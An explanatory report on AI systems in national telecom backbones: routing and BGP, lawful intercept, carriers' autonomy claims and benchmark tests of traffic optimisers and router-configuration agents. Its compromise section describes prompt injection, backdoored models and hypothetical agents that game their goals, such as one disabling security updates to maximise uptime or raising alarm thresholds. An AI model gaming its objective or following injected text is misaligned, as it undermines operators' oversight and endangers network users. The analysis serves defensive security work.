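# AI in Telecommunications Backbones: Routing, Security Monitoring and the Risk of National-Scale Interception

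## How a national telecom backbone works and where AI sits in it

A telecommunications backbone consists of the high-capacity routers and fibre links that carry traffic between cities, carriers and countries. Phone calls, web pages, card payments and government traffic largely share the same equipment. Carriers have long automated much of their network operations, and they now add AI systems that forecast load, look for intruders, choose paths and in some cases change router settings. A management AI is a system of this kind that reads a carrier's network data and recommends or makes changes. What someone could do by controlling one depends on which part of the network it reads or changes.

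### One message, from a phone to another carrier

Suppose someone sends a photo from a phone to a friend in another city who uses a different carrier. The phone cuts the photo into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address, and sends them by radio to a base station. The base stations make up the radio access network. A transport network of fibre and microwave links takes the packets to the carrier's core, which in a modern mobile network is mostly software. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in mobile networks, lists the core's main parts as a function that handles access and keeps track of moving phones, another that manages each data session, and a third that processes the packets.

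A photo from a home connection skips the radio leg and the mobile core. It travels over fibre, cable or copper to a local exchange, where the carrier's equipment matches the line to a subscriber. After that the two journeys are much alike. The packets enter the backbone, pass from router to router towards the edge of the carrier's network, cross a link into the second carrier's network and make the same trip in reverse. (Most messaging apps would also send the photo through the app company's own servers. This adds a stop but no new kind of equipment.)

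A router is a specialised computer with many fibre ports and a table that pairs blocks of addresses with outgoing links. When a packet arrives, the router looks up the destination and sends the packet out on the matching link. If two entries match, the router uses the more specific one, so an entry for a block of 256 addresses overrides an entry for a block of 65,536 that contains it. Each router chooses only the next link in a packet's route, so a wrong entry in one table can send traffic astray even when every other router works correctly.

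### How routers choose paths

Inside one carrier's network, routers commonly build their routing tables using a protocol such as Open Shortest Path First. Engineers assign each link a number called a cost, the routers exchange reports about which links are working, and each router computes the route with the lowest total cost to every destination. If the direct link between two cities costs 10, and the links through a third city cost 3 and 4, traffic goes through the third city because that route totals 7. If one of those two links fails, the routers report the failure to one another and traffic shifts to the direct link within seconds. The routers accept one another's reports, which is reasonable when one company owns them all.

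That assumption fails between carriers, but the protocol they use still relies on it. According to the White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024), the internet consists of about 74,000 independently run networks, all of which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes. A network's border routers announce to their neighbours the address blocks they can reach, directly or through others. Each announcement lists the networks that traffic would cross on the way. A border router can receive announcements for more than a million blocks, often with several paths to each, and it selects one best path per block. Each network sets its own selection policy, typically preferring routes learned from its customers or routes that cross fewer networks.

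BGP was not designed to check whether a network has the right to announce a block of addresses, whether someone altered a message in transit, or whether an announcement breaks the business terms between two neighbours. A false announcement, called a route hijack, can therefore draw traffic to a network that should not receive it. A route leak, in which an announcement spreads beyond its intended scope, can do the same by accident. Routers also prefer the most specific entry for an address, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in draft guidance from January 2025 that other networks will widely accept a false announcement if it covers a smaller block than the genuine one. Signed records of who may announce which block partly close these gaps where networks use them.

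### Three layers, and who can reach them

Engineers divide the work of a network into layers called planes. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a terminology document from the Internet Research Task Force, gives definitions that still hold. The forwarding plane passes packets on, drops them or alters them. The control plane, which includes the routing protocols just described, decides how packets should travel and keeps the forwarding tables up to date. The management plane monitors, configures and maintains the devices. Carriers use it to set link costs, write BGP policy and decide which accounts may log in to a router. It changes forwarding rarely, but it can install all or part of a device's forwarding rules at once.

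In most networks, the control plane has run inside each router across the country, while the management plane has traditionally been central. An intruder who takes over one router gains access to the traffic that crosses it and could try to mislead its neighbours, but one who takes over the management plane can change every router that the plane configures.

Software-defined networking also centralises path choice. A controller holds a map of the whole network, computes paths and sends the results to the routers. Ameur and colleagues name several such controllers whose programming interfaces let other software, including AI, request routes or trigger a reconfiguration. The controller belongs to the control plane by function, but staff and programs reach it through administrative accounts, much as they reach the routers' settings, so for security purposes it is also part of the management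 plane.

In December 2024, after intrusions at major carriers, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, which recommends how carriers should set up the management plane. It says staff should log in from dedicated workstations, over a management network physically separate from the one that carries customers' traffic. A central server should check each person's identity and role. The master copy of every configuration should sit in a central store, from which software pushes it to the devices, and the devices should send their logs to a central collector. Some carriers probably did not work this way when the guidance was issued. A central store lets a carrier overwrite an intruder's change to a router, but anyone who gained control of the store could rewrite the configuration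 of every router.

Engineers run the backbone from the network operations centre, where they watch telemetry (the measurements, alarms and logs that equipment reports) and send configuration changes back. They also use operations support systems, software that records what equipment the carrier owns, which services run on it and which faults are open. A management AI usually connects here, because the data and the accounts with permission to make changes are already in place.

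### The lawful intercept system

Carriers also keep equipment for copying communications. A lawful intercept system lets authorities with legal authorisation tap a customer's traffic. *Lawful Interception (LI); Lawful Interception Architecture* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes the usual sequence. An agency obtains a warrant from a court or another authority and presents it to the carrier. The carrier works out which identities on its network, such as a phone number or an account, belong to the target. An administrative function then sets up the tap, and the carrier removes it when the authorisation expires or the agency asks.

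The copying happens at points of interception inside the network. *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (Rizzo, 2022) describes how each point detects the target's communication, extracts its content or data about it, and passes the result to a mediation and delivery function. This function then forwards the result to the agency's monitoring facility. Metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) and content travel over separate interfaces, and a warrant may restrict which metadata and content the agency receives.

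ETSI's design separates the interception system from the rest of the carrier's systems by sorting functions into trust domains, groups that share the same access rules, and controlling what passes between them. The separation cannot be total in a mobile core that runs as software, because the carrier's systems create and remove network functions as demand changes, and the points of interception are inside those functions. The interception system must therefore coordinate with the software that manages them, and Rizzo describes a further function that supplies it with information about the network's layout. A management AI could control the network functions that contain the interception points, but it would have no authority over the points themselves if the carrier follows the standard. What a given carrier has actually built depends on national law and the age of its equipment.

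### Three kinds of AI

"AI in the network" covers programs that have little in common. What each program reads and what it can change matter more than the label.

A predictive model uses telemetry, such as traffic counts, error rates, alarms and login records, to produce a forecast or a classification. It might forecast the load on a link at six in the evening or score how unusual a login looks. The 5G core has a standard analytics function that predicts where users will move and flags abnormal traffic. A predictive model affects the network only when an engineer or a script acts on its output. An engineer who sees no warning may look elsewhere, or a script may block a connection once the score passes a threshold.

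An optimiser computes paths for traffic. It takes the network map, the capacity of each link and the present or forecast demand, and returns a plan for spreading the traffic. One common aim is to minimise the highest load ÷ capacity on any link, so that no link runs much fuller than necessary. For example, if 90 gigabits per second must travel between two cities over routes with capacities of 100 and 50, the best split is 60 and 30, which leaves both routes 60 per cent full. Some optimisers solve this with classical mathematics, while others learn a strategy by trial and error in simulation. Whether the classical ones count as AI is debatable, but both kinds expose the carrier in much the same way once a controller applies their output without review. An optimiser can move a great deal of traffic quickly through the controller, but it cannot create accounts or delete logs.

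An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes several steps using tools. Ameur and colleagues describe each step as choosing an action *a* from a policy π(*a* | *o*, *m*, *G*), where *o* is what the agent has just observed, *m* is its memory and *G* is its goal. The result of the action becomes part of the next observation, and the agent then chooses again. An agent that receives an alarm about lost packets might read the router's log, consult the manual, compare today's configuration with yesterday's, draft a correction and, with permission, apply it. It can read almost any text, including fault tickets, emails and suppliers' documents. Its tools and accounts may let it change anything from nothing to the configuration of every router, depending far more on the access the carrier grants than on the model.

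In their survey, Ameur and colleagues conclude that language models are too slow for control loops shorter than 10 milliseconds, which pushes agents towards slower planning and management tasks. The slowest of these systems therefore tends to end up in the plane with the widest reach. Much of the work surveyed is research, so it is better evidence of where engineers want to put agents than of where carriers run them.

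The different kinds of AI can also work in sequence. In ETSI's standard for "zero-touch" network management, a predictive model detects a fault, a second analysis traces its cause, and a planner, increasingly an agent, selects the remedy. An error at the start can pass down the whole chain. The industry body TM Forum uses a scale of autonomy levels, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), to grade how much of the chain runs without a person.

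### Four forms of compromise

A management AI counts as compromised when it serves an attacker, or acts against its operator's instructions, while appearing to do its job. This appearance separates compromise from an ordinary breakdown, which staff can see and repair. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, compares an agent under an attacker's control to an insider threat, because the agent's access is legitimate.

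The system can reach that state in four ways, which largely match the categories in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The document distinguishes ordinary software flaws from hostile data, deliberate backdoors and models that cause harm without having been tampered with.

The simplest attack is to steal the AI's credentials. Agents log in to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and a thief who has them can give orders in the agent's name without touching the model. The logs then show those orders as the agent's own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that organisations make theft easier when they leave keys unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. The thief gains whatever access the account has, which may be only telemetry for a forecasting model but may include permission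 to reconfigure routers for an agent.

In a false-input attack, the attacker controls what the model reads without altering the model or compromising its accounts. An intruder can try to make hostile traffic look ordinary to a classifier. An optimiser depends on accurate measurements. In the example above, a false report that the larger route had failed would make the optimiser send 90 gigabits per second onto a route that can carry only 50. Agents face prompt injection, in which the system wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. Tickets, emails and web pages may all contain text written by outsiders. Prompt injection is worse in one respect, because it can give an agent a different task, while false measurements mislead an optimiser about the task it already has.

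A tampered model or compromised supplier introduces a fault before the carrier switches the system on. Someone may have corrupted the training data or built in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that serves whoever put it there. NIST groups corrupted training data with hostile input, but for a carrier it resembles a backdoor, because careful handling of live data will not remove it. Attackers can also tamper with software outside the model. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor third-party tool in an agent's workflow and gains the agent's excessive privileges. A supplier that serves several carriers could also deliver the same fault to all of them, affecting more networks than a password stolen from one carrier.

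The last form involves no attacker. A model may pursue its goal in a way that breaks its operator's instructions or defeats their purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, a network agent judged by the number of open alarms might raise the threshold that triggers them. NIST calls such a model "uncompromised" because nobody has interfered with it, a distinction that helps investigators look for the cause.

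Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that most respondents to NIST's notice thought agents add something new to the older problems of software security. They saw established security practice as still relevant but in need of adaptation. The respondents chose to take part, and their agreement does not measure how often any of the four forms occurs.

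### Interception, diversion and disruption

Interception means that someone without authority reads or copies communications or their metadata. Diversion means traffic passes through or ends up in a network where it does not belong. Disruption means traffic fails to arrive or arrives too late to be useful.

One act can cause more than one of these harms. As NIST notes, a network that attracts traffic with a false BGP announcement can read the traffic and then forward it to its rightful destination. The traffic is then both diverted and intercepted, but users still get their data. If the network drops the traffic or lacks the capacity to carry it, service is disrupted. An attacker can also intercept traffic without diverting it, because routers can send a copy of passing traffic elsewhere while they deliver the original. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks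 Worldwide* (2025) lists this among the methods of the hackers often known as Salt Typhoon.

Encryption limits what an interceptor can learn, but it does not protect against disruption. If two phones encrypt a message end to end, an interceptor using the carrier's equipment cannot read it but can still see which devices communicated, when, and how much data they sent. Ordinary phone calls and text messages do not have this protection inside the carrier's network.

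Only the management plane makes all three harms possible, because a configuration change can start copying traffic, alter BGP policy or shut down a link. A corrupted predictive model could at most conceal such a change or trigger a needless response to a false alarm. A corrupted optimiser could overload links and, if it also chooses the exits to other networks, divert traffic. An agent permitted to configure routers could cause any of the three harms, within the limits the carrier has set on the agent's accounts.

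## What carriers have put AI in charge of

Carriers rarely publish what their AI systems are allowed to change. They publish autonomy levels, case studies written with suppliers and, since 2025, certificates from TM Forum. These sources show that AI-based systems in a few Chinese transport networks repair some faults without waiting for approval. In most other named cases, an AI diagnoses the fault and an engineer decides what to do. There is less evidence for systems closer to the national backbone.

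### What Level 4 requires

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* reproduces TM Forum's definitions of the six levels. At Level 0, people do every task that varies with conditions, with some help from monitoring software. At Level 1, software performs a repetitive subtask that staff have set up in advance. At Level 2, it runs a closed loop, detecting a condition and responding without a person, but only on particular equipment and by fixed rules. At Level 3, it adapts to changing conditions within some parts of the network, under policies that staff can reprogram. Level 4 adds prediction and decisions that span several parts. At Level 5, the software would run every service, everywhere, throughout the service's life.

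TM Forum grades five activities: noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), Level 4 software handles the first four and shares the fifth with people. It may therefore act without human approval, although a person still chooses its goal. Level 4 applies only to "select scenarios", each of which is one kind of work in one domain, such as fault management in the radio network.

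A certificate can therefore be very narrow. Australia's first Level 4 validation, which NBN Co earned in June 2026, covers only how its fixed wireless service copes with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. Ericsson, the supplier, said an AI agent predicts the problem, finds its cause and applies a fix without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The validation does not cover NBN's fibre network. By contrast, text from the mobile standards body 3GPP, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, requires a whole network's overall level to reflect all the individual scopes and scenarios.

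The scoring also gives little weight to whether the AI changes the network. China Telecom Guangdong's *IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire subscenarios* (2025) gives the formula for faults in an IP network, the routers and links that carry internet traffic. The carrier answers eight questions, and the best answer to each earns 4 points. The score is Σ *wᵢsᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is a question's weight and *sᵢ* the points for it. Identifying and tracing faults and risks carries 55 per cent of the weight, while carrying out a repair and checking it carries 10 per cent. A system that never changed a router but earned full marks for everything else would still score at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 out of 4.

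Saudi Arabia's stc announced a score of 3.6 for this scenario, according to Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, but readers can't tell from the score which answers lost it the other 0.4. China Mobile (2025) gave a fuller breakdown for its core network in Guangdong, which also scored 3.6. It rated itself A on finding and locating faults, but B on testing fixes in advance and on carrying them out.

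### Certificates and the March 2026 assessment

TM Forum began validating these self-assessments in June 2025. The carrier supplies evidence, such as screenshots and reports, and reviewers compare it with the score the carrier claims. They also request further evidence, as in TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on the Philippine carrier Globe, where they wanted proof that software turned goals into policies automatically, "rather than manually configured one by one". But reviewers still rely on what the carrier provides, and some of the published evidence is limited. China Mobile Guangdong's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025), for example, masks many of its screenshots to protect intellectual property.

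In March 2026 TM Forum published an assessment of carriers' progress towards Level 4. As Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) recounts, the assessment announced "significant change" after years of "tinkering at the edges", and cited 37 certifications that TM Forum had presented the previous November. (TM Forum's press release from November, which TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) carried, gives 35 new certificates for 21 operator networks and a total of 48. These include Levels 2 and 3 as well as Level 4. In June 2026 TM Forum counted 40 validations for 17 operators. The figures do not reconcile, perhaps because some counts treat provincial subsidiaries as separate operators or leave out the lower levels.)

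The assessment put most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In TM Forum's survey, 21 per cent of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. With 125 respondents, that rise amounts to two or three people. TM Forum also found its own evaluation tool too subjective and high-level and is revising it, so certificates awarded before the revision are based on the version it criticised.

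### Claimed and actual automation

Some suppliers are blunter. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) reports that operators at an industry conference in London described themselves on stage as Level 3.4, 3.7 or 4. Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, which sells automation products to carriers, said they had "probably bumped up" their public positions. He said one extremely large North American carrier had privately acknowledged being somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. Anderson did not name the carrier, and Blue Planet benefits when carriers believe they have more automation to buy, but suppliers also hear things from customers that a survey would miss.

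Anderson's colleague Gabriele Di Piazza objected that a carrier that automates one function, such as power monitoring, has not reached Level 4. Under TM Forum's rules, however, a carrier can reach Level 4 for a single scenario, so it can hold a valid certificate while running most of its network manually. Some of the gap between what carriers claim and what they have automated therefore comes from differing definitions of Level 4.

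All the surveys found few carriers near Level 4 overall, but their estimates of how far away the rest are differ. Each came from an organisation with a stake in automation. IBM and Google Cloud sell AI to carriers, while Accenture and Bain advise companies on such projects. TM Forum represents both carriers and suppliers. Two software companies, Amdocs and Pegasystems, sponsored the webinar on TM Forum's March report, according to its *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). Google Cloud's figures appear in PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*.

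| Survey | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TM Forum, in Fierce Network | 125 people at 80 companies | 21% at Level 3 or above |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, with TM Forum | Telecom executives | Average level 1.9; 6% at Level 4 |
| Bain, with TM Forum data | Self-assessments by 45 carriers | Most carriers at Levels 1–2 across their whole network |
| Accenture, in Fierce Network | Telecom carriers | 79% at Level 0 or 1 |
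| Google Cloud, in PYMNTS | Telecom executives | 56% run AI agents in production |

Surveys like these record what people believe or wish to report about their own companies. They also count companies rather than traffic, so a small island carrier can count as much as China Mobile. Google Cloud's 56 per cent seems inconsistent with TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, where almost a third of respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations and most were still planning to introduce agents. The most likely explanation is that an agent "in production" may be answering customers or processing bills rather than running the network.

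Bain's breakdown by task is more useful here than any overall average. Carriers scored themselves 3.9 on average for saving energy and 2.7 for managing faults, but only 1.9 for change management, the work of altering equipment or its configuration. The change management score is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring write access, the permission to change a device's settings. Bain blames old operations support systems, equipment from many suppliers and data that departments do not share. No North American carrier contributed to the data, so it cannot confirm or refute Anderson's story.

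Change management is the task carriers have automated least, as the low score shows, even though they have the most reason to automate it. TM Forum attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to human error during change management, and carriers want software to reduce those errors.

### What named carriers run

China Mobile has the most detailed public record. In 2023 its Guangdong subsidiary handled 30,000 fault tickets a month on its IP backhaul, the network that links base stations to the core. According to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*, back-office experts spent an average of 45 minutes on each ticket, or about 22,500 hours a month. China Mobile and Huawei built a set of agents and a language model with more than 10 billion parameters to take over much of this work. They tried them in two provinces and then began deploying them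 across the country.

China Mobile Henan's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025) describes a system that reads alarms, logs, fault tickets and minute-by-minute measurements of traffic, packet loss and delay. An engineer explains in ordinary language how to handle a type of fault, and a language model turns the explanation into a diagnostic procedure. When a ticket arrives, the system runs the procedure, names a cause and drafts a repair. If a tunnel (a set path across the network) has failed, the system also computes an alternative path and moves the traffic to it. It does this without prior human approval but keeps a history for staff to review.

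This automatic switching gives the AI write access to the network, but the class of fault that China Mobile Henan uses to illustrate it accounted for 0.02 per cent of tickets in Henan and 1.14 per cent in Guangdong. About nine in ten of Henan's tickets concerned boards, fans, optical parts and ports. The examples for these faults end with instructions for a technician to make repairs that an AI agent cannot, such as reinstalling a board or replacing a severed cable.

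The evidence is weakest on routing itself. Both subsidiaries gave themselves top marks for handling faults in routing protocols, including BGP, but neither supplied an example because neither network had produced a ticket of that kind. The marks did not raise their overall scores, both 4.0, because fault types without tickets had no weight in the calculation. But they are no evidence that the AI can repair a broken BGP session. China Telecom Jiangsu's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025) gives the same category 10 per cent of the weight, so scores of 4 from different carriers may not cover the same work.

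China Mobile reports that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut back-office staffing by more than 30 per cent and average repair time by 30 per cent. It puts the total saving at the equivalent of 5,500 people a year, about a tenth of the workforce in the areas concerned. These are the company's own figures, and labour savings do not measure how often the AI was wrong.

China Telecom's Guangdong branch gives its system broader permission to act. The system collects processor load, memory use, port status, traffic and logs from Huawei, ZTE, FiberHome and H3C routers, many of them every five minutes. One model predicts when a processor will become overloaded. Language models then trace the causes of faults and write repair plans from a knowledge base. If a fault needs no physical work and is of a type eligible for automatic repair, the software makes the repair and checks the measurements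 to see whether service recovers.

China Telecom Guangdong therefore seems to approve actions by category, in advance. An engineer who asks for a diagnosis in conversation can decide whether to go ahead with the maintenance task. But field staff can also use an assistant, the Xiao ONE Robot, which recommends a repair and can trigger it directly. The carrier's worked example of automatic handling, an overloaded processor, describes what the system can do but not how reliably it does it. Some of the protocols the system uses to collect data also let engineers log in and configure devices, so its account permissions matter even when it is only reading data.

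In most of the best-known projects outside China, AI only gives advice. Deutsche Telekom started with the radio network, where its RAN Guardian agent flagged 237,000 events in early 2026. According to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026), the company says the agent cut the time to manage major events from hours to about a minute. The event count does not measure how often the agent was right.

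A second system, MINDR, extends the method to the transport network and the core. Deutsche Telekom's *DT MWC2026 Factsheet MINDR* (2026) describes a set of agents that combine signals from all these domains, trace the root cause of a service problem and produce "clear, actionable insights". IoT M2M Council's *Google adds agentic AI to Deutsche Telekom network* adds that MINDR will "support autonomous, explainable remediation", but does not make clear whether it would apply a remedy itself or pass one to an engineer. Deutsche Telekom had tested the system and planned its first production releases for later in 2026, although a Google Cloud vice-president says in the company's *MINDR AI agents in the network* that the self-healing network "is being realized today".

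AT&T's agents correlate telemetry, look for the causes of alerts, open fault tickets and propose code patches, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Turns to Autonomous AI Agents to Slash Fraud*. Converge Digest reports that every workflow built with AT&T's agent tool includes human approval points. The first of these workflows in production updates customer service requests, and the gains PYMNTS describes, higher satisfaction and shorter waits, are also in customer service.

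In June 2026, Nokia and Google Cloud announced six AI agents for Nokia's fault-monitoring software. The agents analyse and recommend, but engineers must approve any action that affects the network, as TeckNexus' *Nokia and Google Cloud Put AI Agents Inside Network Operations* (2026) explains. Nokia scheduled the service for September 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *TM Forum's DTW Ignite 2026* (2026). The announcement shows how Nokia designed the product, but evidence of how well the agents work would have to come from a carrier that uses them.

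Swisscom tried AI agents on the task where carriers score worst. Working with Cisco's research arm, it recreated a configuration change that had once caused an outage and had agents test it on a digital twin, a software copy of the network. The agents flagged the error that had caused the outage, and the corrected version passed, Outshift by Cisco reports. This was a proof of concept on a fault already known to exist, and the agents only checked a proposed change. Testing changes on a copy is still a sensible place to start, because a false warning wastes some time but doesn't disrupt traffic.

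According to TelecomTalk, TM Forum credits Swisscom with Level 4 operations in parts of its IP transport network. But at a recent industry panel, BT's head of mobile networks, Reza Rahnama, said it was too early to let agents run fully closed loops because they might cause faults, and Swisscom's lead architect for network and infrastructure IT agreed, according to TahawulTech. Both accounts can be true if Swisscom's Level 4 functions rely on older kinds of automation rather than agents. Telia is equally cautious. *Telia's path to building trust in multi-agent telecom networks* (Pearce, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Telia's head of architecture for IT production said the company was "at the beginning of this journey" and had started with simple agents.

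### Write access to backbone routers

The strongest evidence of AI changing networks without human supervision comes from provincial networks in China. China Mobile's systems move traffic to another path after a tunnel fails, and China Telecom Guangdong's system carries out certain remote repairs. It is uncertain how much of this work AI does. Routers and controllers have used fixed methods to reroute traffic around failures for decades, and the China Mobile evidence does not establish whether a learned model chooses the new path or only diagnoses the fault while conventional software switches the traffic.

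Carriers have been more willing to let software change the radio network than the backbone. T-Mobile says its autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a storm in January 2026. According to an IEEE ComSoc article that drew partly on an AI research tool, Verizon uses agents for planned configuration changes and other tasks in a radio network of 60,000 sites. Carriers may be more cautious towards the middle of the network because a bad setting on a backbone router can affect several cities, while a bad antenna setting spoils coverage around one mast.

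Level 4 claims closer to the backbone often concern planning or customer services rather than control of the backbone itself. Telefónica's Vivo holds Level 4 for creating and planning its transmission network, and one of the two results it cites is a 60 per cent cut in budget approval time. Orange reports Level 4 for a service that lets business customers manage their own connections, which normally runs on top of the backbone without controlling it. Telecoms Tech News reports that TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptional cases. That finding does not rule out many routine changes being made without review.

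The two China Mobile subsidiaries and China Telecom Guangdong give no example of an AI that changes BGP policy, and they do not say which commands the AI's accounts may issue or who can expand those permissions. Deutsche Telekom and AT&T describe what their agents diagnose, which reveals little about the agents' credentials. Carriers have good security reasons to keep such details private, so their silence is only weak evidence that no AI has write access to a national backbone.

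## Tests of AI that routes traffic and configures routers

Carriers publish little about how often their AI makes a bad change. Researchers provide better evidence of competence by testing optimisers and AI agents on recorded traffic and simulated networks. Learned optimisers spread traffic about as well as exact methods when the traffic resembles their training data, but some do much worse when it does not. In a recent test, agents that configure routers completed from 5 to 85 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model. On larger networks, even strong models often left a repair unfinished or broke something that had been working.

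### Traffic engineering as an optimisation

Traffic engineering is the optimiser's job: choosing what share of the demand between each pair of cities takes each available path. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMTE*, write the usual goal, keeping the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible, like this:

minimise max (*fₑ* / *cₑ*) over all links *e*

Here *cₑ* is the capacity of link *e*, and *fₑ* is the total traffic that the chosen shares put on it. The shares of each demand cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

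Suppose 90 gigabits per second (Gb/s) must travel between two cities over two links, with capacities of 100 and 40 Gb/s. Sending everything over the larger link fills it to 90 per cent and leaves the other idle. If the larger link carries *x*, the loads as fractions of capacity are *x*/100 and (90 − *x*)/40. Moving traffic to the smaller link lowers the first and raises the second, so the best split makes them equal. This puts about 64.3 Gb/s on the larger link and 25.7 on the smaller, with both about 64 per cent full. If demand then jumps by 20 Gb/s, the single-link plan would put 110 Gb/s on a link that can carry only 100, while the same proportional split would leave both links about 79 per cent full.

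In a backbone, hundreds or thousands of demands compete for the same links, and operators need software to find the best way to split traffic among them. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes how large cloud companies do this on the networks between their data centres. Every 5 to 10 minutes, a controller collects the network map and the demands, solves a linear program (an optimisation whose goal and limits use only weighted sums of the unknowns) and reprograms hundreds of routers.

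The solver finds the best plan for the demands it receives, but those demands are estimates. Devraj and colleagues examined a commercial cloud network in which independent controllers manage different regions. Controllers measuring the same traffic over the same period disagreed by more than 10 per cent on a quarter of all source–destination pairs. A small difference in the input can make a linear program choose a completely different plan, so one region may send 100 Gb/s along a path where the next region has reserved only 50 Gb/s. These conflicts could overload links by 30 per cent, even though no learned model was involved and nobody had tampered with the measurements.

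### Learned optimisers

A learned optimiser uses a neural network trained on past traffic to do some or all of the solver's work. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023) presented DOTE, an influential design that computes the next set of shares directly from recent demands. It skips the forecast because an accurate forecast can still lead to a poor plan.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two cities that send traffic to a third. Each city can split its traffic between its own direct link and a link that both share, and every link can carry 1 unit. At any moment one city needs to send 5/3 units and the other 5/6, and each is equally likely to be the busier one. Each city's demand averages 1.25 units, and the best plan for that average sends two-thirds of each city's traffic over its direct link. But the busier city would then put 5/3 × 2/3 ≈ 1.11 units on a link that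 can carry only 1. Sending 60 per cent over the direct links keeps every link within capacity whichever city is busier. A system trained to lower the load on the busiest link can learn the 60 per cent split, but training a system only to forecast demand does not favour that split.

Yuan and colleagues built LMTE, which uses part of a language model for this. It keeps the first eight layers of Meta's LLaMA 3 unchanged and adds small trained networks that convert traffic measurements into input for the model, and the model's output into shares. The researchers tested it on recorded traffic from three research networks of 12 to 23 nodes (roughly, routers), and on synthetic traffic for two networks of 158 and 197 nodes. On the two larger networks, the busiest link was on average 8 to 15 per cent less loaded than under the best competing method. LMTE also ran more than ten times as fast as a commercial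 solver. This speed advantage may matter less than it seems, because Devraj and colleagues' ordinary linear programs took 16 to 37 seconds on one of their larger test networks, well within a five-minute cycle.

### Traffic unlike the training data

Yuan and colleagues tested how well LMTE and an earlier learned optimiser, FIGRET, perform when traffic drifts. They trained both on single quarters of each traffic record, tested them on the final 15 per cent, and compared the results with training on the first three quarters together. Training on a single quarter made FIGRET perform 5.8 to 30.6 per cent worse and LMTE 2.5 to 16.7 per cent worse. Both did worst on GÉANT, the European research network. In the 90 Gb/s example, a 30.6 per cent rise in load would take the links from 64 to 84 per cent full, using more than half of the spare capacity without cutting anyone off.

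A system trained on one quarter has seen older traffic and also less of it, so the experiment mixes the effects of age and quantity. Age can't be the whole explanation, because on China's research network FIGRET lost 16.7 per cent when it trained on the most recent quarter and only 10.6 per cent when it trained on the oldest. LMTE also held up well when the researchers added artificial swings in demand, losing no more than 5 per cent, although they had included random bursts and link failures in its training.

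Devraj and colleagues tested DOTE on a production cloud network, training it on 300 consecutive snapshots of demand and testing it on 100 later ones. It kept the busiest link about as lightly loaded as their own solver-based system did on randomly chosen snapshots, but did worse on those that differed most from the training data. They call learned methods "under-deployed" and attribute this to poor generalisation and plans that are hard to interpret. They were promoting an alternative, and 300 snapshots is a small training set. But two of the researchers work at Microsoft and Meta, which run networks of this kind, so their remark about deployment deserves some credence.

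*Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), by contrast, describes a system that generalised well. The system, TELGEN, learns to imitate both the intermediate steps and the answers of an exact solver. It stayed close to the best possible plan on unfamiliar patterns of demand and on networks much larger than those it was trained on. Poor generalisation may therefore be a fault of particular designs, and a system that has learned a procedure may generalise better than one that has learned which answers usually go with which traffic.

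### How a configuration agent works

An optimiser sets the share of traffic each path carries, so its mistakes mostly cause congestion. A configuration agent writes router settings, and its mistakes can also cut off a city or open a route that should stay closed. The agent repeatedly reads the state of the network, proposes a change, applies it, checks the effect and corrects what went wrong.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, includes the full record of one successful run. The network was a ring of four routers named Core, Aria, Eason and Brick, and Core held three blocks of addresses. Traffic for the first block had to enter Core over the link from Brick. Brick had to reach the second block by the longer route through Eason. The third block had to be reachable from Aria and Brick but not from Eason.

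The agent first read the settings of all four routers. It made Core announce the three blocks and made the routes it wanted to discourage look longer. Core rejected one command because the agent had entered it in the wrong part of the settings, and the agent used the error message to correct it. The agent then tried to hide the last block from Eason by changing what Core announced to Aria, and waited 30 seconds for the routers to update one another.

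The check showed that the change had cut off Aria, while Eason could still reach the block through Brick. The new rule had also overwritten the one that steered traffic for the first block, because both applied to the same link in the same direction. Core had accepted the command without an error. The agent found the damage only because it checked a goal it had already worked on. It removed the new rule, restored the old one and put the restriction on Eason itself. It then confirmed the result with test packets and finished on turn 19 of the 20 allowed.

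### Configuration tests on small networks

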